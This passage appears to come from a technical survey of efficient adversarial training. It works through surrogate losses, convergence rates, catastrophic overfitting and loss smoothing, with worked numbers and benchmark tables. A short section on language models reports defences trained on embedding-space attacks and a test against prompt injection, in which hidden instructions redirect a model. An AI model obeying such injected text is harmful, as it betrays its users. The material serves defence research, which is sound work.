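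If a gradient descent step lands outside the cone, a projection returns it to the nearest allowed point. With a Euclidean adversary, the projection has a short formula. For ρ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it maps w = (3, 4), t = 0 to w = (2.4, 3.2), t = 2. With an ℓ∞ adversary, the projection moves every weight towards zero by εs, stopping at zero, and raises t by ρs, where s is chosen so that the result satisfies ρt = ε‖w‖₁. For the same ρ and ε, it maps w = (3, 0.5), t = 0 to w = (2.4, 0), t = 1.2, making the smaller weight exactly zero. Finding s requires sorting the weights, which takes on the order of d log d operations. This is negligible compared with computing a gradient over thousands of examples, but in SGD with one example per step, the projection takes longer than the gradient.

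The paper gives inconsistent values for the smoothness constant, so it is worth computing again. Let V be the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ⟨xᵢ, a⟩² for any direction a of length 1. Along a direction with components a in w and b in t, the second derivative of the objective is the average of h″·(yᵢ⟨xᵢ, a⟩ − ρb)². For the logistic loss, h″ is at most 1/4. The root-mean-square size of the bracket is at most √V‖a‖ + ρ|b|, whose square is at most V + ρ² for a direction of length 1. Therefore

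L ≤ (V + ρ²)/4.

Ordinary logistic regression has the bound V/4. If ρ² is at most V, the reformulation at most doubles this bound, to V/2. The paper's proposition gives the same constant, but for any h with second derivative up to 1, where the correct constant is 2V. The paper also recommends a ρ that generally exceeds √V, so its fixed step size may be too long. Its line search avoids this problem by shortening a step until the loss falls enough.

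The radius does not appear in L, but it still affects the number of steps. Since these problems are convex, τ can now stand for the allowed gap between the loss reached and its minimum. Projected gradient descent closes the gap to τ within LD²/(2τ) steps, where D is the distance from the start to the solution. A small ρ lowers L but makes the final t large, which increases D. Starting from zero and choosing ρ to balance the two effects gives

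LD² = (√V‖w‖₂ + ε‖w‖*)²/4,

where w is the solution. For a Euclidean adversary with V = 1, ε = 0.1 and a solution of length 1, the bound is 16 steps for τ = 0.01. Without an adversary it would be 13 steps for a solution of the same length. An ℓ∞ adversary can have a larger effect. If 784 weights all have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is 28 times ‖w‖₂, and the bound is about 14 times the ordinary one.

The usual method computes the exact attack and takes a gradient step in w alone, on an objective that still has kinks. Zou and colleagues bound its number of steps by 16D²/τ² for a Euclidean adversary and inputs of length at most 1, which gives 160,000 steps in the same example. For an ℓ∞ adversary with inputs in the range from −1 to 1, their bound is d times larger. Actual runs may need far fewer steps than these upper bounds, but the dependence on τ is clearly worse.

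Ribeiro and colleagues compare the following guarantees. The last column sets all constants to 1.

| Method | Error after k steps | Steps for an error of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on exact attacks | 1/√k | 100,000,000 |
| Reformulation, gradient descent | 1/k | 10,000 |
| Reformulation, accelerated | 1/k² | 100 |
| SGD on exact attacks | 1/√k | 100,000,000 |
| Reformulation, SGD | 1/√k | 100,000,000 |
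| Reformulation, SAGA | 1/k | 10,000 |

The accelerated method adds momentum from earlier steps. SAGA stores the last gradient of each example and uses these to reduce the noise in the next step. The reformulation does not improve the convergence rate of plain SGD, because the noise in its gradients limits that rate. In experiments with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the new methods converged faster than training on FGSM attacks.

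Both rates assume that a solution exists at a finite distance. If a linear classifier can separate the data even after perturbation, scaling up its weights always reduces the logistic loss, so there is no minimum. Feng and Paudice, in their analysis of gradient descent on objectives with kinks, therefore compare the weights with a reference point that moves outward at a logarithmic rate.

### Regression and the wheat genome

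The same reformulation does not work for regression, because |r| has a kink for every example. Moving these kinks into constraints would add n variables, and each projection would be a large optimisation problem involving the whole dataset.

Ribeiro and colleagues instead turn the square of a sum into a sum of squares. For positive a and b,

(a + b)² = min { a²/η + b²/(1 − η) : 0 < η < 1 }.

Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives a/η = b/(1 − η), so η = a/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, η is 3/4 and the two terms are 12 and 4, which sum to 16. The identity extends to any number of terms, with each term's share equal to its fraction of the sum.

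For an ℓ∞ adversary, the terms for one example are |r| and ε|w_j| for each feature j. With the shares fixed, the objective is a ridge regression in which each example has its own importance and each weight has its own penalty. The solver alternates between solving this regression and updating the shares. Examples with small residuals gain importance, and small weights receive heavier penalties, which drives some of those weights to zero. A small constant prevents division by zero when a residual or weight reaches zero.

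The motivating application is predicting a trait of wheat from its genome, using 504 lines of wheat and 55,067 genetic features. The solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose package for convex problems, had not converged after a day. Much of the speedup comes from solving ridge regression through a matrix with one row per example instead of one row per feature, which takes about 12,000 times fewer operations for these data by the usual counts.

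In tests with 1,000 to 30,000 features, CVXPY with the commercial solver MOSEK took 2.4 to 5.3 times as long as the new solver. At 30,000 features, CVXPY took 100 seconds and the new solver took 42. The tests used CVXPY's default settings, which somewhat favours the new solver. The advantage over plain gradient descent is clearer. In one test, gradient descent on the non-smooth objective came within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum after 10,000 iterations, while a version of the new solver came within 10⁻¹⁰ after 100 iterations that each took about as long.

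On the wheat data, the adversarially trained model had an R² of 0.35, and the cross-validated lasso had one of 0.38. The ranges of the two estimates overlapped heavily. The adversarial model used the default radius, so it needed no tuning.

### Perturbing features instead of inputs

Kernel methods extend linear models to nonlinear functions. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs and corresponds to an inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where φ maps each input to a list of features that may be infinitely long. The prediction f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ is linear in the features, and the norm ‖f‖ measures how complicated the function is.

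An adversary who changes x changes φ(x) in a nonlinear way, so the closed form for linear models no longer applies. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary change the features directly, by any vector of length at most ε_φ. The model is linear in the features, so the worst-case squared loss is

(|y − f(x)| + ε_φ‖f‖)².

The maximum loss over the ball of radius ε_φ in feature space is an upper bound on the loss under any input perturbation that moves the features by no more than ε_φ. Most feature vectors in the ball do not correspond to any input, so this adversary is stronger than one that can only perturb inputs.

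How large an input change the bound covers depends on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖²), the squared distance between two feature vectors is 2 − 2exp(−c‖x − x′‖²). The bound therefore covers input perturbations up to

√( (1/c)·log(2/(2 − ε_φ²)) ).

With c = 1 and ε_φ = 0.1, this is about 0.071. The paper's table omits the square on ε_φ and gives 0.226, which overstates the protection about threefold. The table's entries for the exponential and Laplacian kernels have the same error.

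The bound can be very loose. Let f be the similarity to a point z at distance 3 from x, so that f(x′) = exp(−‖x′ − z‖²) and ‖f‖ = 1. The function is almost flat near x, so moving x by 0.071 towards z changes the prediction by only about 0.00006. The bound allows for a change of 0.1, about 1,500 times as much, because ‖f‖ depends on the function's height near z as well as its behaviour near x. However, the bound is exact for the linear kernel with a Euclidean adversary.

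The solver uses the identity for (a + b)² with a = |y − f(x)| and b = ε_φ‖f‖. The share of the first term is

η = |y − f(x)| / (|y − f(x)| + ε_φ‖f‖),

and the second has the remaining 1 − η. The paper prints the reciprocals of both shares, which are greater than 1 and so cannot add up to 1 as its own constraint requires. With the correct shares, each round solves a kernel ridge regression in which example i has importance 1 + ε_φ‖f‖/|rᵢ| and the penalty on ‖f‖² is

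ε_φ² + ε_φ·mean|r|/‖f‖.

As in the linear case, the penalty grows with the residuals. Each round takes on the order of n³ operations, the same as one ordinary kernel ridge regression, so robustness multiplies the running time by the number of rounds. Ribeiro and colleagues report that a few rounds usually suffice. The cubic growth is a general limitation of kernel methods. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest approximations for large datasets but do not test them.

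On clean data, the adaptive penalty removes one tuning parameter. If the noise has size σ and the true function has norm R, a radius proportional to 1/√n gives an error of order σR/√n, and setting this radius doesn't require knowing σ or R. Kernel ridge regression needs the ratio σ/R to achieve the same error. But such a radius shrinks as the dataset grows, while a real attacker's radius does not, so the recommended radius for robustness is fixed.

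They compared the methods on the abalone data under attacks on the inputs. The table shows R².

| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
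| ℓ∞ input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training on feature perturbations protected better against input attacks than training on input perturbations did. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature problem is easier to optimise. That is plausible, but the last two rows are suspiciously close to the first. Training on input perturbations had hardly any effect here, so the difference may reflect a weak baseline more than the merits of the upper bound.

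### When robustness makes the objective strongly convex

Training against a distributional adversary can also be easier than training without an adversary. Blanchet and colleagues study linear models with an adversary that may move the examples by a root-mean-square distance of up to ε. By Wasserstein duality, the worst-case loss is the minimum over γ of the average penalised surrogate plus γε²/2. They minimise over the weights and γ together, whereas Sinha and colleagues fix γ.

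The inner search is one-dimensional. Moving an input at right angles to w incurs a penalty without changing the score, so the adversary moves it parallel to w. Changing the score by c requires a movement of at least |c|/‖w‖, which leaves

maximise ℓ(⟨w, x⟩ + c) − γc²/(2‖w‖²) over c.

If ℓ″ is at most M and γ exceeds M‖w‖², finding the maximum is a concave problem in one variable. Bisection solves it by halving an interval, and the number of halvings needed at training step k grows like log₂ k. At step one million, this is about 20, plus a term that depends on the size of the input. Each halving takes a few operations on single numbers, regardless of the number of features.

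For the loss ½r², the minimum over γ has a formula. Let m be the root-mean-square residual. The average surrogate is γm²/(2(γ − ‖w‖²)), and adding γε²/2 and minimising over γ gives

½(m + ε‖w‖)², reached at γ = ‖w‖² + m‖w‖/ε.

The corresponding formula in the paper has a plus sign in the denominator and omits the budget term. These errors would make the worst-case loss smaller than the ordinary loss. The correct formula closely resembles the loss for an adversary with a fixed radius, but it replaces the mean absolute residual with m, which is never smaller.

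With m = ‖w‖ = 1, this γ is 11 at ε = 0.1 and 101 at ε = 0.01. Blanchet and colleagues instead optimise the rescaled multiplier γε, which is 1.1 and 1.01 at those values of ε. Rescaling also increases the curvature. At the best value, the second derivative is ε³ with respect to γ and ε with respect to γε, which at ε = 0.1 gives 0.001 and 0.1. Gradient descent on γ would therefore make very slow progress.

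Their main theorem is that, for small radii, the objective is strongly convex in the weights and the rescaled multiplier together, with a constant proportional to ε. The ordinary loss need not be strongly convex. Suppose a dataset has two examples, both with input (1, 0), and outputs 0 and 2. The second feature is always zero, so the ordinary loss does not depend on its weight. But an adversary can change that feature, so keeping its weight small reduces the worst-case loss. At w = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the second derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to the second weight is ε(1 + ε) = 0.11.

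SGD comes within τ of the minimum in about 1/τ steps when the objective is strongly convex, compared with about 1/τ² when it is only convex. The bisection multiplies the computation by about log(1/τ). By this measure, a robust linear model can take less computation to train than an ordinary one.

The constant in front of the robust problem's 1/τ rate grows roughly like 1/ε as the strong convexity weakens. Ignoring other constants, 1/(ετ) is smaller than the ordinary problem's 1/τ² only when τ is smaller than ε. The faster rate comes from regularisation in general, since adding a ridge penalty to the ordinary problem would also make it strongly convex.

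The theorem has several conditions.

| Condition | Why the theorem needs it |
|---|---|
| The score is affine in the input and in the weights, and the penalty on movement is quadratic | The inner search has one dimension |
| The loss is convex in the score and grows at most quadratically | The worst-case objective is convex, and finite for large enough γ |
| The loss has a bounded second derivative and is locally strongly convex | The inner search is concave, and the data supply curvature along w |
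| The weights lie in a bounded convex set | The same bounds hold for all allowed weights |
| The radius is below a threshold | The best γ is large enough to keep the inner search concave |
| The data are non-degenerate | Neither the residuals nor the scores are nearly all zero |

The squared-loss formula shows why the last condition matters. The norm ‖w‖ curves in every direction except along w, where it is linear, so the data must provide the curvature in that direction, which they can do only if enough of the scores are nonzero. The curvature from the norm is also multiplied by m, so it weakens as the residuals approach zero, which rules out exact fits. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the theorem with least squares on fewer examples than features, but this case meets their conditions only if the allowed set excludes all weights that fit the data exactly.

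Logistic regression satisfies the conditions on the loss, but the hinge loss of support vector machines does not, because it has a kink. The guarantee returns to 1/τ² steps for such losses, and also when the radius is too large. The threshold on the radius does not depend on the number of examples. Statisticians usually shrink the radius as they collect more data, so they tend to meet this condition eventually, but someone defending against an attacker with a fixed radius may not.

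Deep networks fail the first condition in two ways. Their output is not affine in the input, so the inner search has as many dimensions as the input and generally no closed form. It is not affine in the parameters either, so a convex loss does not make the objective convex. The second failure occurs even in a network with two linear layers and one input, whose output is w₁w₂x. The worst-case loss still has a formula, because the network is linear in x. For x = y = 1 it is

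½(|1 − w₁w₂| + ε|w₁w₂|)².

At the origin, the second derivative along the direction w₁ = w₂ is −1 for the ordinary loss and −0.9 for the worst-case loss with ε = 0.1. The adversary adds a little upward curvature, as it does in linear models, but far too little to make the objective convex.

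## Replacing the maximum by one gradient step

The worst perturbation for a deep network has no formula. But if the loss is smooth in the input, it is almost linear over a small enough ball, and there is a formula for the maximum of a linear function over a ball.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at the clean example x. Suppose g changes by at most L times the distance moved, where the adversary's norm measures the distance and the dual norm measures the change. For Euclidean length, this L is the constant L_zz from the penalised problem. Then for every perturbation δ

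|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩| ≤ (L/2)‖δ‖²

Within radius ε, ⟨g, δ⟩ is at most ε‖g‖*, so the worst-case loss is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖* + Lε²/2. The adversary may also choose the δ that attains ε‖g‖*, and the loss there is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖* − Lε²/2. The first-order surrogate

ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖*

therefore differs from the worst-case loss by at most Lε²/2. With a gradient norm of 2 and L = 10, the numbers are as follows.

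| Radius ε | Correction ε‖g‖* | Largest possible error Lε²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

The error can be as large as the correction once ε reaches 2‖g‖*/L. Suppose the loss rises by 2δ + 5δ² when a one-dimensional input moves by δ. At ε = 0.5, the worst rise is 2.25, but the surrogate gives 1. If the loss instead changes by 2δ − 5δ², the worst rise is 0.2, at δ = 0.2, and a full step to δ = 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25.

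Robust training also makes the approximation harder to justify, because it reduces the gradient norm, and with it the correction, but the possible error shrinks only if L falls too. The problem can be worse in the ℓ∞ norm, where L can be up to d times its Euclidean value for an input with d coordinates.

### The squared gradient norm

To first order, the penalised adversary maximises ⟨g, δ⟩ − (γ/2)‖δ‖². With Euclidean length the best δ is g/γ, and the surrogate becomes

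ℓ(x) + ‖g‖²/(2γ)

For γ > L, the exact correction lies between ‖g‖²/(2(γ + L)) and ‖g‖²/(2(γ − L)). With ‖g‖ = 2, L = 10 and γ = 100, this range is 0.0182 to 0.0222, and the first-order approximation is 0.02. The approximation is poor when γ is close to L. In the squared-loss example with γ = 1.1, it gives a surrogate of 0.95, while the exact value is 5.5.

Squaring the norm removes its kink at zero, which matters because training pushes g towards zero. For the loss θδ, the gradient g is θ, so the constrained surrogate is ε|θ| and the penalised one is the parabola θ²/(2γ). Squaring helps less for an ℓ∞ adversary, because ‖g‖₁² still has a kink wherever one coordinate of g changes sign while another is non-zero. The smoothness constant of the squared penalty also depends on third derivatives of the loss, whereas the constant for the exact penalised surrogate depends only on second derivatives.

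*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that gradient penalties can also make a convex training problem non-convex. For logistic regression with one weight w and a single example with x = y = 1, the exact worst-case loss is convex in w. But at ε = 0.6, the first-order surrogate has a second derivative of −0.05 just to the right of w = 0.

### The same penalty from distributional robustness

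The distributional adversary leads to a gradient penalty too. Suppose it may move the examples by a root-mean-square distance of ε, and let G be the root-mean-square gradient norm over the training set. By the duality theorem, one adds γε²/2 to the average penalised surrogate and minimises over γ. To first order, the amount added to the ordinary loss is

min over γ of { γε²/2 + G²/(2γ) } = εG, reached at γ = G/ε

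Keeping the curvature term and replacing γ with γ − L in the second fraction gives εG + Lε²/2. The upper error bound is therefore the same as for a single example.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved a general version for Wasserstein distances of any order p. For p = 2, the penalty is εG. For p = ∞, which limits every example to a distance of ε, the penalty is ε times the plain average of the gradient norms. If two examples have gradient norms of 1 and 3 and ε = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0224 for p = 2 and 0.02 for p = ∞. It is larger for p = 2 because that adversary can move the steeper example further. Their error bound for smooth losses is twice the one above because they use the largest gradient change along the path rather than adding up the changes.

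For p = 1, the worst-case loss of a linear classifier with logistic or hinge loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖*, at any radius ε. The p = 1 adversary can move a tiny fraction of the data very far, to where the loss is steepest.

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, asked how much the lowest achievable worst-case loss rises with the radius when the model can be retrained. For p = 2, it initially rises at the rate G, measured at the ordinary minimiser with the smallest G, so retraining brings no first-order improvement over that minimiser. For the loss ½(θ − 1)² + θδ, the ordinary minimiser θ = 1 has a worst-case loss of ε, and the robust minimiser θ = 1 − ε lowers this to ε − ε²/2, an improvement of 0.5% at ε = 0.01. For tiny radii, the choice among equally good ordinary solutions therefore matters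 more than whether one trains against an adversary. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends this kind of expansion beyond the first order.

### Differentiating a gradient

Training on ε‖g‖* requires the derivative of an input gradient with respect to the parameters. Let v be the direction of norm 1 that maximises ⟨g, v⟩. If it is unique, Danskin's theorem lets us hold it fixed, and the gradient of the surrogate is

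∇θℓ(x) + ε∇θ⟨∇ₓℓ(x), v⟩

The second term is a matrix of mixed second derivatives multiplied by v. Automatic differentiation can compute this product without building the matrix by running a backward pass through the backward pass that produced g. This takes a modest multiple of the time needed for an ordinary gradient, but the intermediate results of both passes have to stay in memory.

A finite difference avoids the second derivative. Moving the input by εv changes ∇θℓ by approximately the second term, so

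∇θℓ(x) + ε∇θ⟨∇ₓℓ(x), v⟩ ≈ ∇θℓ(x + εv)

The right-hand side is the ordinary parameter gradient at a one-step adversarial example. For an ℓ∞ adversary, εv is ε·sign(g), the FGSM perturbation. One-step adversarial training is therefore gradient-norm regularisation that replaces the second derivative with a finite difference. For the loss ½(θx)² with θ = x = 1 and ε = 0.1, the surrogate's gradient is 1.2 and the one-step gradient is 1.21, which is also the gradient of the exact worst-case loss.

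Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed GradAlign, a method that requires differentiating gradients because it penalises differences between the input gradients at neighbouring points. On CIFAR-10 it took 2.8 times as long as FGSM training and used 45% more memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, it took 4.4 times as long, longer even than multi-step PGD training. GradAlign compares two gradients, so a plain gradient-norm penalty should take somewhat less time.

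### Passes and measured times

Training with K attack steps needs K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, while ordinary training needs one. To measure actual training times, Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each of more than twenty methods, using the same settings. They tested the networks with AutoAttack.

| Method | Training time | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
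| FGSM | 1,996 s | 37.3% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1,902 s | 43.1% |
| N-FGSM, with more noise | 1,941 s | 47.8% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 48.0% |
| LIET, which removes label information | 2,605 s | 50.0% |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 44.3% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 7,027 s | 50.5% |

PGD training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training. The benchmark doesn't include ordinary training, but Johnson and Rim's timings on MNIST suggest that one inner step makes an epoch about 1.5 times as long, while counting passes suggests twice as long. By these estimates, PGD training took roughly 5 to 7 times as long as ordinary training would have, which is within the range Sinha and colleagues reported for their own method.

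The best one-step methods came within about half a percentage point of PGD training with averaged weights, and took well under half the time. This comparison is fairer than one with plain PGD training because the one-step methods also averaged their weights. The 37.3% for plain FGSM makes the method look better than it is, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD attacks on held-out images. A network trained with plain FGSM can lose nearly all of its robustness later in training.

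### Catastrophic overfitting

This loss of robustness is called catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the one-step attack it trains on but fails against stronger attacks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero.

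The Taylor bound helps explain the collapse. It is useful only while L stays small, but L depends on the weights, and nothing in the one-step loss keeps it small. Suppose that moving an input by δ along the attack direction raises the loss by

A·sin(πδ/ε)

The one-step attack moves to δ = ε, where the rise is zero for any A. The worst input is at δ = ε/2, where the rise is A. With A = 1 and ε = 0.1, the curvature reaches 987 and the error bound is 4.9, yet the one-step loss equals the clean loss. A gradient-norm penalty would detect this bump, because the slope at the clean input is 31. The penalty would miss a loss that is flat at the clean input and rises only further out.

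Teymourian and colleagues found a similar pattern in a collapsed network trained with steps of 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but stayed high for one of 6/255. They also derived a warning sign from the curvature. If H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, a small step αv turns the input gradient g by an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖, where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to g. One-step training already computes the gradients at both ends of the step, so monitoring the angle takes almost no extra computation. In one run, the alignment between these gradients began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

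Another early sign of the collapse is that the attack lowers the loss on some training images, as the full step does for 2δ − 5δ². *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the perturbed images abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse.

Pan explains the collapse by looking at the weights. When he moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Gradient descent on this loss therefore does little to move the weights back to the robust ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack. These accounts are compatible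 with the curvature explanation, since a network that responds strongly to a tiny trigger must have a loss that changes quickly near the image.

### Remedies and how far they carry over

A random start varies where the attack ends, so the network has to lower its loss at more than one distance. Random starts raised accuracy in the benchmark, but the standard deviation over three runs was 5.3 points, which suggests that they are unreliable. The larger noise of N-FGSM reduced the deviation to 0.4 points. GradAlign acts on the curvature directly and did about as well as N-FGSM, but took nearly three times as long.

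The 2025 work on abnormal examples reports that penalising them during training eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation. The method worked on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, reaching 47.4% accuracy. But in Pan's Tiny-ImageNet results its accuracy was 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so the claim doesn't hold for every dataset.

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, uses the curvature to choose the step size. In the earlier example, 2δ − 5δ², the slope halves from 2 at the clean input to 1 after a trial step of 0.1. If it keeps falling at that rate, it reaches zero at 0.1/(1 − ½) = 0.2, the true maximiser. SORA makes this estimate from earlier batches, which adds almost no computation, then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the estimated size.

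On CIFAR-10 the rule nearly always chose the largest step allowed, which suggests that the loss was close to linear. The rule made more difference on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for both N-FGSM and the penalty on abnormal examples. Teymourian and colleagues ran the rival methods with settings from earlier work, which favours SORA, but they also searched for better settings and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

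Pan lets the drift happen and then undoes it by resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs of his one-step method collapsed without this reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training.

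The outcome is sensitive to the timing of the reset. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later and ended at 7.9%. The reset can't fix plain FGSM training, because in that case the running average drifts too. Pan also acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

### Attacks that change only a few pixels

One-step training does much worse against sparse attacks, which can completely change a limited number of coordinates. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) report that CIFAR-10 networks trained with one-step sparse attacks had 0.0% accuracy under a strong sparse attack, compared with 36.2% for networks trained with 20-step attacks.

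The size of the perturbations is one reason to expect this. A common training budget for sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 is 360 coordinates, which allows a Euclidean movement of up to 19, compared with at most 1.7 for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. For the same Euclidean L, the largest possible error of the Taylor approximation is about 120 times as large for the sparse attack.

Changing the step size doesn't solve the problem, because the one-step attack perturbs the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues tested points on the line between each clean image and its one-step perturbation. For the network trained at the test budget, accuracy on these points never fell below 69%, although the stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero. GradAlign and adaptive step sizes were therefore ineffective or insufficient.

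Smoothing the loss helped. With a training loss that trades off clean and robust accuracy, one-step training reached 31.0% and 20-step training reached 61.7%. Zhong and colleagues combine such a loss with soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes. They report that this removes the collapse and greatly narrows the gap to multi-step training.

### Language models

The inner search takes much more computation for text, because words are discrete and an attacker can't follow a gradient from one word to the next. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates that R2D2, which trains language models on discrete attacks, uses less than 3% of its computation to update the weights. The search for attacks uses the rest, so the total is more than 33 times the computation for the updates alone.

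In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. Their attack takes ten gradient steps within a small Euclidean ball around each embedding.

| | R2D2, discrete attacks | Embedding attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes per attack | 2,565 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
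| Examples per batch | 256 | 64 |
| Time per weight update | 1,567.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Time per example | 6.1 s | 0.05 s |

The reported 299-fold saving compares the total number of passes in whole training runs. Per example, the measured saving is about 120-fold. Ten steps still made training take about ten times as long as it would without attacks. A one-step version gave comparable robustness but left the model slightly less useful, so the linear approximation was good enough in that experiment.

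An embedding attack is a surrogate in a second sense, because most points in the ball don't correspond to any word. A low loss on these points isn't an upper bound on the loss on real text. But Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained on embedding attacks resisted text attacks much better. The losses under the two kinds of attack had a correlation of 0.99, though the reported p-value implies only four data points.

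Results from 2026 are mixed. *SecPO* (2026) tested training on embedding attacks as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. In six configurations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. The embedding-space search takes less compute, but it brought no benefit in this test. MixAT is a compromise that mixes some discrete attacks into embedding-space training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it takes about as long as using embedding attacks alone.

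## Smoothing a worst-case loss that is not smooth

The penalised surrogate is smooth only when the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, and gradient-norm surrogates have kinks. When neither surrogate is suitable, one can soften the maximum, add noise to the input, or smooth the loss over nearby parameters. These methods all change the objective, and a smaller change generally means a larger smoothness constant.

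### A soft maximum over a list

Suppose the adversary chooses from K fixed perturbations, which give the losses ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓ_K(θ). The soft maximum of these losses is

S(θ) = (1/μ) log( exp(μℓ₁) + … + exp(μℓ_K) )

Here μ is the inverse temperature, not a strong concavity constant. The sum is at least its largest term and at most K times that term, so S is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most log(K)/μ.

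The gradient of S is a weighted average of the K loss gradients, with weights proportional to exp(μℓ_k). Differentiating again gives the weighted average of the second derivatives plus μ times the covariance of the K gradients. All the perturbed inputs are within ε of the clean one, so their gradients are within εL_θz of the gradient there. S is therefore smooth with constant

L_θθ + μ(εL_θz)².

In the earlier example, the losses are θ₁ and θ₂ − θ₁, and stepping from the origin against either gradient raises the worst-case loss. With μ = 10, the smoothing error is at most 0.069. The largest variance of the gradients gives a smoothness constant of 12.5, so the standard step size is 0.08. The first step moves against the plain average of the gradients, (0, 0.5), which lowers the second loss to −0.04 and leaves the first at zero. The first loss then has a weight of 0.6, so the second step moves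 against (0.197, 0.401), very close to the ideal (0.2, 0.4), and lowers the worst-case loss to −0.016. With μ = 100, the error is at most 0.0069, but the smoothness constant is 125, so the step size is ten times smaller.

Each training step takes K pairs of passes per example, about as many as PGD with K steps, though they can run in parallel. The list has to stay fixed during training, because if a search picks new perturbations after every update, the list can change abruptly and the smoothness bound no longer applies.

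### When the perturbations fill a ball

A ball contains infinitely many perturbations, so an average has to replace the sum. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, use

(1/μ) log E[ exp(μℓ(θ; x + δ)) ], with δ uniform in the ball.

They derive the surrogate from an adversary who picks a probability distribution over the ball and is penalised for departing from the uniform one. For continuous losses, the surrogate converges to the worst-case loss as μ grows. But it is a lower bound, because an average cannot exceed a maximum, so a low value does not certify robustness.

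The gap depends on the dimension. Suppose the loss is linear in the perturbation, its gradient has d equal entries, and the worst perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball raises the loss by 1. The soft maximum then gives the following increases.

| Inverse temperature μ | d = 1 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| 78,400 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

The value depends only on μ/d, so getting the same accuracy with 784 pixels as with one requires a μ 784 times as large. For a linear model, the smoothness constant in the weights is με²/3, so it grows by the same factor.

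Nonlinear losses behave similarly. Shrinking the ball towards the worst input to a fraction s of its radius leaves a fraction s^d of its volume. If the slope of the loss in the input is at most g, the loss in the smaller ball is within 2sεg of the maximum. Choosing the best s bounds the error by (d/μ)(1 + log(2μεg/d)), provided μ is at least d/(2εg). The factor d replaces log K.

Wang and colleagues show that the surrogate becomes a gradient penalty for small radii. If με is large, the penalty is ε‖g‖*, where g is now the input gradient. If με is small, it is με²/2 times the variance of ⟨g, b⟩, with b uniform in the unit ball. For an ℓ∞ adversary, this is με²‖g‖₂²/6, which gives the 0.021 in the first row of the table.

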